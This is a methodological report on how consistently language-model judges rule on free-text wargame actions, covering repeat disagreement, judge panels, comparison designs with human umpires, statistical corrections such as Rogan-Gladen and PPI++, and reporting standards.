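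The three points are uncertain. When Epstein recalculated the intervals by leaving out one game at a time, both included zero. The Opus repeat runs also used an agent program with its own instructions and tools, while the comparison with Gemini used direct calls to the model. Switching Opus between these set-ups changed 5.0 per cent of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14.6 per cent under the free one. Neither rate is clearly different from how often Opus disagreed with itself on repeat runs.

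When a model judge gives different answers to the same case, it also appears to disagree with a rulebook more than it does. The free judges changed about 12 per cent of the formula's outcomes, and slightly more than half of those changes came from their own inconsistency.

### How changed rulings affect conclusions

The panel changed 40 of the formula's outcomes, some to success and some to failure, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The free Opus judge changed 47 outcomes, for a net gain of nine successes. Gemini under the free method changed 44, mostly to failure, for a net loss of 20. The pass rate alone would therefore have shown a difference for Gemini but hardly any for Opus or the panel.

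Epstein recalculated the exercise's four published findings from each adjudicator's outcomes to see whether such changes affect what people learn from it. Each finding is an event that occurred in some of the nine games, and the table shows how many.

| Event | Rulings it depends on | Formula | Six model adjudicators, first run | Four repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
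| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 or 7 |
| The investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |

The finding about the next generation depends on 15 rulings, and its count changed under four of the six model judges. The count also changed in all four repeat runs, rising once and falling three times. The finding about release conditions depends on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every first run and dropped to eight in only one repeat.

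The agents resume the work if one particular action succeeds, so a single changed outcome can reverse the finding for that game. The release condition instead depends on a resource that builds up over many actions until it passes a threshold, so opposite changes tend to cancel. If one ruling decides an event in each of nine games, the chance that the finding changes in at least one game is 79 per cent when the judge changes 15.9 per cent of outcomes, and 23 per cent when it changes 2.9 per cent.

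However, the number of rulings behind a finding doesn't fully predict its stability. The finding that depends on 11 rulings moved less than the one that depends on 15, perhaps because the deciding rolls were further from the target. A finding based on hundreds of rulings can also be fragile if the total is close to its threshold. Epstein offers the link as a hypothesis, and four findings are too few to support much more than that.

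The experiment also covers only one scenario, and much of the scripted text recurs from game to game, so the 378 actions are not fully independent evidence. Epstein tested exercise software from a consultancy he founded, which could profit from wider use of these methods. He repeated the runs six weeks later without fixing the exact model versions, so silent updates may explain some of the changes. No human umpires ruled on the actions, so the experiment shows how much the rulings vary, but not which are right or how often people would agree with them.

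### The ceiling on agreement with people

A judge's repeat disagreement, *f*, limits how closely it can match anyone else. If a judge passes action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two independent runs on that action give different outcomes with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Repeat disagreement is the average of this probability over all actions.

Now compare the judge with the most favourable human reference possible, one that always gives the judge's own more common ruling. A single run departs from this reference only when the judge gives its less common ruling. Call the probability of that *s*ᵢ, the smaller of *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p*ᵢ. Because *s*ᵢ is at most one half, 1 − *s*ᵢ is between one half and 1, and so

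$$s_i \;\le\; 2s_i(1-s_i) \;\le\; 2s_i$$

The middle term is the action's repeat disagreement, so the average of *s*ᵢ over all actions must be between *f*/2 and *f*. The maximum expected agreement between one run and even this best-matched reference is therefore between 1 − *f* and 1 − *f*/2.

| Judge and method | Repeat disagreement | Ceiling on agreement is between |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 97% and 99% |
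| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 94% and 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 87% and 93% |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 84% and 92% |

Actual agreement will fall below the ceiling, because no real panel of human adjudicators will match a judge's usual rulings perfectly. Inconsistency in the adjudicators' own rulings cannot raise the ceiling, provided it is independent of the judge's. The same bounds hold for rulings with more than two possible answers, because two runs match with a probability between *m*² and *m*, where *m* is the probability of the judge's most common answer. If a study reported 95 per cent agreement for a judge that disagreed with itself on 15.9 per cent of repeat rulings, luck or reporting only the best run would be a likely explanation.

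The ceiling depends on how the inconsistency is distributed. If Opus under the free method were equally likely to give either verdict on 32 per cent of actions and always gave the same verdict on the rest, its ceiling would be 84 per cent. If it were equally likely to depart from its usual verdict on every action, the ceiling would be 91 per cent. Two or three runs per action cannot distinguish these cases, because the chance that three runs are not unanimous is 3*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a given verdict on one run, and this is always one and a half times the chance that two runs differ. Four runs can distinguish them, because actions on which both verdicts are equally likely split two against two in three cases out of eight, while actions with only occasional departures rarely do.

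The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Epstein started each Opus repeat twice by mistake, and the two copies saw some of each other's earlier rulings. If this made their rulings more alike, the true disagreement between repeats is higher than 15.9 per cent and the ceiling is lower.

### Turning off the randomness

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a word fragment from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely candidate. Epstein used the providers' default temperatures and did not record them, so his figures show the variation an ordinary user would get, not the least variation possible with these models.

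Lowering the temperature usually makes a judge more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 11 essay-scoring judges, attributes 38 to 100 per cent of the variation between repeated scores to running the judges at a temperature of 0.7.

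Some inconsistency usually remains at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at this setting on standard comparisons of chatbot answers, with the model version fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent. A likely cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that providers process many users' requests together. The grouping affects how the computer rounds its sums, and a tiny difference can change a close verdict. The true rates may be higher, because the provider may have answered some repeats from a stored copy.

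Another judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 4.9 per cent of its verdicts on the same benchmark. All the changes came from about one comparison in eight, where two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time. Random verdicts would disagree 50 per cent of the time, so this rate suggests a ceiling in the lower part of its possible range.

As in the wargame, the changes mostly cancelled out in the totals. Gemini ranked the same models highest in all ten runs, although the Sonnet judges' top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Changing the judge made more difference than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should plausibly beat the other. Twelve of these expectations held in every Gemini run, but only eight held with every judge that assessed them. Differences between models are easier to see when each judge is fairly consistent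 with itself, whereas under Epstein's free method the judges' inconsistency nearly hid them.

A judge that contradicts itself less often doesn't necessarily agree more with people. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models decide whether news summaries were consistent with their articles. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones), measured against human labels.

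| Judge | One run (standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% (2.1) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 69.8% (0.5) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% (0.3) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off sampling, which makes the model give the same answer every time, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points for all three judges. These losses are no larger than one standard deviation between ordinary runs, so they are weak evidence of harm, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that there is a trade-off between consistency and performance. It is clearer that turning off sampling didn't help, whereas taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

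A judge run without sampling gives the same ruling every time, which may not be the one it would give most often with sampling. If it would pass a bluff in 55 per cent of sampled runs, it will either always pass or always fail that bluff without sampling, and repeated runs won't show that the case was close. Eliminating repeat disagreement removes the ceiling it puts on agreement with people, but doesn't bring the judge's rulings any closer to theirs.

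Taking the majority of repeated runs improves agreement with people only where they share the judge's usual view. Suppose a judge passes an action in 80 per cent of runs. If the human umpires also pass it, taking the majority of three runs raises expected agreement from 80 to about 90 per cent. If they fail it, agreement drops from 20 to about 10 per cent. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports the same problem in essay scoring, where repetition makes a biased score more precise. The judges' severity barely changed with the temperature. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained raters on only one of four sets of essays.

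*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that check whether an AI agent used its software tools correctly. Varying the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed the judges' average agreement with a rule-based scorer by at most 0.6 points. Individual verdicts may still have changed in both directions, as they did in the wargame, because such changes can cancel out in an average.

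### Panels of models

Combining several judges might reduce the effect of any one judge's inconsistency or bias. In 2024, Verga and colleagues tested a panel of smaller models from different developers and reported less bias and closer agreement with people than with a single large judge. Most later studies find that a panel performs better than its average member but not better than its best one.

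In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus. Their majority vote had 0.74, no better than the best single judge. Verma and colleagues found the same with six judges, though they compared them with a rule-based scorer rather than with people. A panel is therefore useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but finding the best one requires comparing the models with human rulings.

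Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, finds that panels gain so little because the judges' errors are not independent. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority would have matched the human majority on about 94 per cent of items. It matched on 72.0 per cent, and the best single model matched on 71.8 per cent.

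The models tended to make the same errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the nine models it was 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes, and a four-member panel like Epstein's would be worth 1.8. By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

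Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, because errors were only slightly more correlated within a developer's models than between developers. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9 per cent of items. An error here is an answer that differs from the human majority's, so some shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, however, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

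Panels can make total scores very steady. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, graded the same answers three times by majority vote of three models, checking 5,414 claims each time. The total score had a standard deviation of only 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points. If verdicts change independently, about 130 to 190 changed verdicts between two gradings would produce that much variation. Those changes hardly affect a benchmark's total score, but they matter to a player whose action depends on one of the changed verdicts.

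Epstein ran his panel only once, so we don't know how often a second run would give different outcomes. When he left out one of the four members, 3.8 per cent of outcomes changed on average, and no member had much more influence than the others.

He also expected a wide spread of odds within the panel to identify hard cases. To measure the spread, he first had to convert each target and modifier into odds. In one ruling the four targets ranged widely, from 11 to 17, but the modifiers offset most of the difference, and the odds were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent.

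| Gap between the highest and lowest odds | Actions | Outcomes that differ from the formula's |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15 | 44 | 9.1% |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | 248 | 10.9% |
| Over 0.35 | 86 | 10.5% |

The spread did not predict which outcomes changed (correlation 0.02). But the changes in this test were the 40 departures from the formula, and the panel might agree firmly that the formula is wrong. The test therefore doesn't show whether a wide spread predicts which rulings change when the same panel rules again.

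The software also counted a member as unsure if its stated confidence was below 0.4. This never happened in 1,511 rulings, where the lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. Yet Opus and Gemini changed about one outcome in seven when they ruled again under the free method. A designer who wants to send doubtful cases to a human umpire would probably learn more from running the judge several times than from its stated confidence.

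## Designing and reporting a comparison with human adjudicators

A direct comparison requires a set of free-text actions, several people who rule on them separately, and a model judge that rules on the same actions with the same information. The statistics are fairly routine. Most of the possible mistakes are in choosing the actions and controlling what each adjudicator knows before ruling.

### Choosing the actions

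The actions should come from recorded games, and the researcher should sort them by type and difficulty before looking at any rulings. A random sample would consist mostly of routine actions, on which almost any judge agrees with people, so the researcher should add extra contested ones. Two adjudicators from outside the main panel can identify these by giving odds for a larger pool of actions. An action counts as contested if their odds differ widely or fall near 50 per cent. Choosing actions on which the model and a person have already disagreed would bias the measured agreement downward.

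If contested actions are more common in the sample than in ordinary play, the overall agreement rate has to allow for the difference. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of ordinary play but 40 per cent of the sample, and the model matches a human on 95 per cent of routine actions and 60 per cent of contested ones. Agreement in the sample is 81 per cent, but weighting each group by its share of ordinary play gives 91.5 per cent.

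Some actions should appear in two versions, such as a plain attempt and the same attempt with a spurious reason attached, and each person should see only one. This would show whether a bad argument sways human adjudicators too, which the Call of Cthulhu benchmark could not test.

### Giving everyone the same information

Each adjudicator, human or model, should receive the same rules, description of the situation, history and player's text. Epstein notes that his model judges never received the full state of the game, which a human umpire would have had. If umpires who knew the full state had ruled on the same actions, some of their disagreement with the models would have come from this difference in information.

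The history should include the original result of every earlier action. In Epstein's replay, each judge's history contained its own earlier rulings instead, so two judges that differed in the first turn had slightly different histories by the last. Showing everyone the original results avoids this, although an adjudicator may have to continue from a result she would never have allowed.

Each person should rule without seeing the others' rulings or the model's. Someone who sees a ruling before making her own may accept it even if she would have ruled differently, so an answer key that game masters approved can't replace independent rulings. Once all the rulings are in, the panel can discuss its disagreements and identify any that came from misreading the record.

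For each action, the form can ask five questions in this order:

1. Is the action allowed, and does it need a roll?
2. What are the odds of success, and what are the lowest and highest odds you would accept?
3. Which results would be reasonable: success only, failure only, or either?
4. If you had to choose one result without a die, which would it be?
5. What happens next?

Adjudicators give the odds before the single verdict because someone who has already announced a success may choose odds that justify it. For the same reason, nobody should see the die roll until the odds are recorded. Some wargamers already do something similar. In a method Epstein takes from Tom Mouat's guide to argument-based games, all participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates together.

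The order of questions can also affect a model's verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, varied whether a judge wrote its reasons before or after its verdict on medical and scientific answers. Judges that gave the verdict first returned more favourable verdicts. In seven of eight settings, their verdicts also changed least when the instructions became stricter or more lenient. The reference labels came from three stronger models, so the experiment doesn't show which order agrees best with people. Since the order can change the verdicts, a researcher should settle the whole prompt in advance, using actions that are not part of the comparison.

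The model should rule on each action several times. *Reliability without Validity* recommends at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching off, since a cached reply would look like perfect consistency. A fourth run helps show whether changes in the rulings come from a few close cases. If a game will use a higher temperature, the researcher should test the model at that temperature. The reported agreement should be the average over all runs, not the best run. Ideally, the human adjudicators should also rule again on perhaps 40 of the actions a few weeks later.

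### Why the history and the dice stay fixed

Once two umpires rule differently, their games diverge and soon have few actions in common. Even if a similar action came up in both, the players would be responding to different events, so Epstein argues that nobody could trace a different result in turn five to that turn's ruling. A comparison of single rulings therefore needs the same history and die roll for every adjudicator.

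Comparing whole games can still show whether a change of adjudicator affects how games end. A researcher would randomly assign groups of players to a human or a model umpire and compare how often the spy is caught, how long the games last or what the players conclude. Each game counts as one observation. If guards catch the spy in 40 per cent of games under human umpires and 60 per cent under the model, the researcher needs nearly 100 games with each type of umpire for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Simulations with software players can reach that number, but exercises with human players rarely can. The comparison would not show which rulings caused a difference, and it could miss errors that cancel out.

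### How many rulings are enough

If a model and a human agree on 85 per cent of 200 independent actions, the 95 per cent interval is

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.85 \pm 0.05$$

Actions from the same game are not independent, because they share a scenario, players and often a disputed fact. If each game supplies *m* actions and the correlation between agreements within a game is *r*, the interval widens by a factor of

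$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With 20 actions per game and a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens by a factor of about 1.4, from 5 points either way to 7. The 200 rulings then give about as much information as 103 independent ones. At 85 per cent agreement, even this small correlation means that the underlying agreement rate typically varies by about 8 points from game to game.

| 200 rulings, 85 per cent agreement, correlation 0.05 | 95 per cent interval, points either way |
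|---|---|
| 40 games with 5 actions each | 5.4 |
| 20 games with 10 actions each | 6.0 |
| 10 games with 20 actions each | 6.9 |
| 4 games with 50 actions each | 9.2 |

Using more games and fewer actions from each improves precision, but adjudicators must read more histories. The table's intervals are also slightly too narrow for the smallest numbers of games. With ten games, replacing 1.96 with the critical value for so few games widens the interval to about 8 points.

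The correlation is unknown in practice, but resampling by game avoids the need to estimate it. The researcher draws games at random with replacement until there are as many as in the study, keeps all the rulings from each drawn game, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives the interval. To compare human-human agreement with model-human agreement, the researcher calculates both from the same drawn games and records the difference each time.

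Rao and Callison-Burch warn that resampling individual decisions usually makes results look too precise, because one mistake can affect several decisions about the same item. Resampling whole games keeps those decisions together, but Epstein cautions that his intervals are probably still too narrow because they come from only nine games. When there are few games, it is useful to check the results by leaving out one game at a time.

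Adding more actions to a study does not make up for having few human adjudicators. A study with three adjudicators may measure precisely how those three rule but provide little evidence about how a fourth would.

Epstein plans a human audit in which two wargamers rule on 40 of his actions without seeing the models' rulings. At 85 per cent agreement, 40 independent rulings give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The audit would therefore reveal a serious mismatch but could not distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

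### Correcting a success rate for known errors

A designer who has measured a model's errors may want to run new games with the model alone and estimate how often human umpires would have ruled success. The invented example of 200 actions gives the error rates needed for this estimate. The model passed 150 of the 160 actions that the human passed (93.75 per cent) and 20 of the 40 that the human failed (50 per cent).

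Call these two shares *s* and *f*. If people would pass a share θ of actions, the model should pass *p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{0.9375 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

If the model judge passes 85 per cent of actions, the implied human rate is therefore 80 per cent. If it passes 70 per cent in a harder set of games, the implied human rate is only about 46 per cent. This judge's raw rate is too high when people would pass fewer than 89 per cent of actions, and too low when they would pass more.

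As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, the method requires a judge that does better than random guessing, so *s* must exceed *f*. If the two are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty. For *n* new actions, and error rates based on *m*₁ human successes and *m*₀ human failures,

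$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(s-f)^2}$$

With 1,000 new actions, the estimate of 46 per cent has an interval of about 21 points either way, even if all the actions are independent. Nearly 90 per cent of the variance comes from having only 40 actions that humans ruled failures. If the original 200 rulings had included 140 failures and 60 successes, the interval would have been about 14 points either way. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between failures and successes. Adding only obvious failures would bias the estimate, because the model probably catches those more often than ordinary ones.

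It can be better to use the same human effort to rule on the new actions directly. Human rulings on a random 200 of them would estimate the success rate, as people judge it, to within about 7 percentage points without any correction. For a judge equally accurate on successes and failures, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the correction can beat this approach only if the judge is right at least 85 per cent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was that accurate, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

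### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction allows the success rate to change between the old and new games, but it assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same. Players can easily break that assumption by learning which arguments the model accepts. Suppose people would pass 45 per cent of the new actions, and the model now passes 60 per cent of the actions they would fail, up from 50. The model's overall success rate is then 75 per cent, which the correction turns into 58 per cent. This estimate is 13 points too high, and the error can't be detected from the model's rulings alone.

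A new mix of actions can have the same effect. If the model rarely passes climbs that humans fail but often passes bluffs that humans fail, a scenario with a larger share of bluffs raises *f* even though the model rules as before. Correcting each action type separately deals with this, but it requires enough human rulings of every type. The only reliable check is a fresh sample of human rulings from the new games.

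*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, describes two further limits of the correction. If a judge reports no faults, the correction can't estimate how many it missed; only human checks can. The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the rate being corrected. For example, error rates per action can't correct the share of games in which the spy escapes.

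Comparing two groups of players is even riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used model judges to compare the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With one judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The correction increased the error because the judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's.

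A wargame that compares human players with software players could have the same problem if the referee favours text from its own model. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each group and the difference between the groups. A large difference is a clear warning, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction produced a spurious difference between them even though the intervals for the difference in judge quality included zero.

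### Combining new human rulings with model rulings

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need for constant error rates by having people rule on a random sample of the new actions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = H + \lambda\,(M_{\text{all}} - M_{\text{sample}})$$

*H* is the share of sampled actions that people pass, and the two *M*s are the shares that the model passes among all the actions and in the sample. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose the model passes 70 per cent of 1,000 new actions. In a random sample of 100, it passes 66 per cent and people pass 44 per cent. The model's lower pass rate in the sample suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest. With λ at 1, the estimate is 48 per cent.

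A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this judge λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 46 per cent. If the model's rulings were worthless, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would be the human rate. Because this judge is weak, adding its 1,000 rulings only makes the 100 human rulings about as informative as 125.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction and Fiedler prefers PPI++, mainly because they consider different situations. Lee and colleagues consider human labels collected earlier, from data that may have a different success rate. Prediction-powered inference fails in that situation. Applied to the old 200 actions with λ at 1, it would give 80 + (70 − 85) = 65 per cent for the harder games, whereas the correct figure is 46 per cent if the error rates still hold. Fiedler assumes new labels for each model under test.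 With such labels, PPI++ gave the right direction in biology with both judges, though it overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler also cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which found PPI++ more precise than the older correction for yes-or-no labels.

A designer who can get human rulings from the new games should therefore use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction is a fallback for when only old rulings are available and there is good reason to think the error rates still apply.

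Either method needs an interval that allows for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to compute it. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs with known answers. They resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates to reflect the uncertainty in those rates and applying the correction. A game study can do the same with games in place of papers. If the human rulings behind the error rates also come from a few games, the researcher should resample those rulings by game too.

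### Choosing a small set for people to judge

Expert umpires may have time for only 20 or 30 rulings, and a random sample of that size can easily be unrepresentative. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to choose a better one. For a game, the method would work as follows:

1. The judge and several other models rule on all 200 actions.
2. The researcher calculates the judge's average agreement with the other models on the full set.
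3. A computer draws 20 random subsets of, say, 25 actions and calculates the same agreement on each.
4. People rule on the subset whose figure is closest to that of the full set.

The other models only help to choose the subset, and the final estimate uses the human rulings. Unell and colleagues tested the method on 15 sets of human ratings, with each of five models in turn as the judge. Compared with random selection, it reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7 per cent and needed about a third fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. The reduction in error was 27 per cent for the intraclass correlation but only 9 per cent for Krippendorff's alpha.

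The benefit is less dependable for a researcher who runs only one study. The method had a lower average error than random selection in 84 per cent of comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 54 per cent of individual trials. With 50 human ratings, it did better in fewer than half of the trials for both alpha and the intraclass correlation. It is most useful when very few human ratings can be collected.

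The method works only if a subset with typical agreement between models also has typical agreement between the judge and people. This might not hold for refereeing. If every model accepts the same spurious arguments, the models will agree about those actions, and a subset chosen to match that agreement may contain too many or too few of them. One precaution would be to fix the number of actions of each type first, then apply the method to subsets with that mix. Unell and colleagues did not test this variant. They also studied scores rather than yes-or-no rulings, so their results are more relevant to odds than to verdicts.

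### What to report

Epstein proposes that any study with a model judge publish an adjudication statement, a paragraph covering eight items on how the judge reached its rulings. Rao and Callison-Burch offer an 11-point checklist for agreement statistics. The two overlap little, and the following list combines them.

| Item | What to state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication method | How far the judge may depart from the rules, and whether it may decline to rule | Epstein |
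| Judge | Exact model version, provider, temperature, reasoning and output settings, surrounding software, and handling of failed calls | Epstein |
| Instructions | The full prompt or rubric, and the order of the actions | Epstein |
| Type of answer | Yes or no, ordered categories, odds or text, with any weights for partial disagreement | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Agreement | The table of counts for each decision, with observed agreement and kappa | Rao and Callison-Burch |
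| Missing rulings | How many refusals, ties and unusable answers occurred, and how the study counted them | Both |
| Level of analysis | Whether a figure pools all decisions, averages over decision types or compares complete rulings | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Panels | Agreement among the judges, and a separate table of counts for each | Both |
| Human check | Who ruled, on how many actions, and how often they disagreed with the model | Epstein |
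| Repeat disagreement | The share of rulings that change when the same judge rules again | Epstein |
| Judge's share | How much of the result depends on judgement and how much on fixed rules or bookkeeping | Epstein |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | The number of rulings that could change each main finding | Epstein |

Epstein filled in the statement for his own experiment, but it has gaps, such as the unrecorded model settings. These details are easy to save during a study but often impossible to recover afterwards.

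Both lists omit how often the human adjudicators agreed with one another on the same actions and what information the adjudicators and the model each had. For refereeing, agreement among the humans is the most important figure, because readers can't interpret the model's agreement with people without it. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their checklist assumes reliable human labels, which is doubtful for open-ended tasks.

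A comparison should next report how often repeated rulings on the same action disagree, since this limits how closely the model could match anyone. It should tabulate the counts separately for each action type and show which errors favour the player. The number of rulings behind each conclusion matters most in games meant to inform a real decision.
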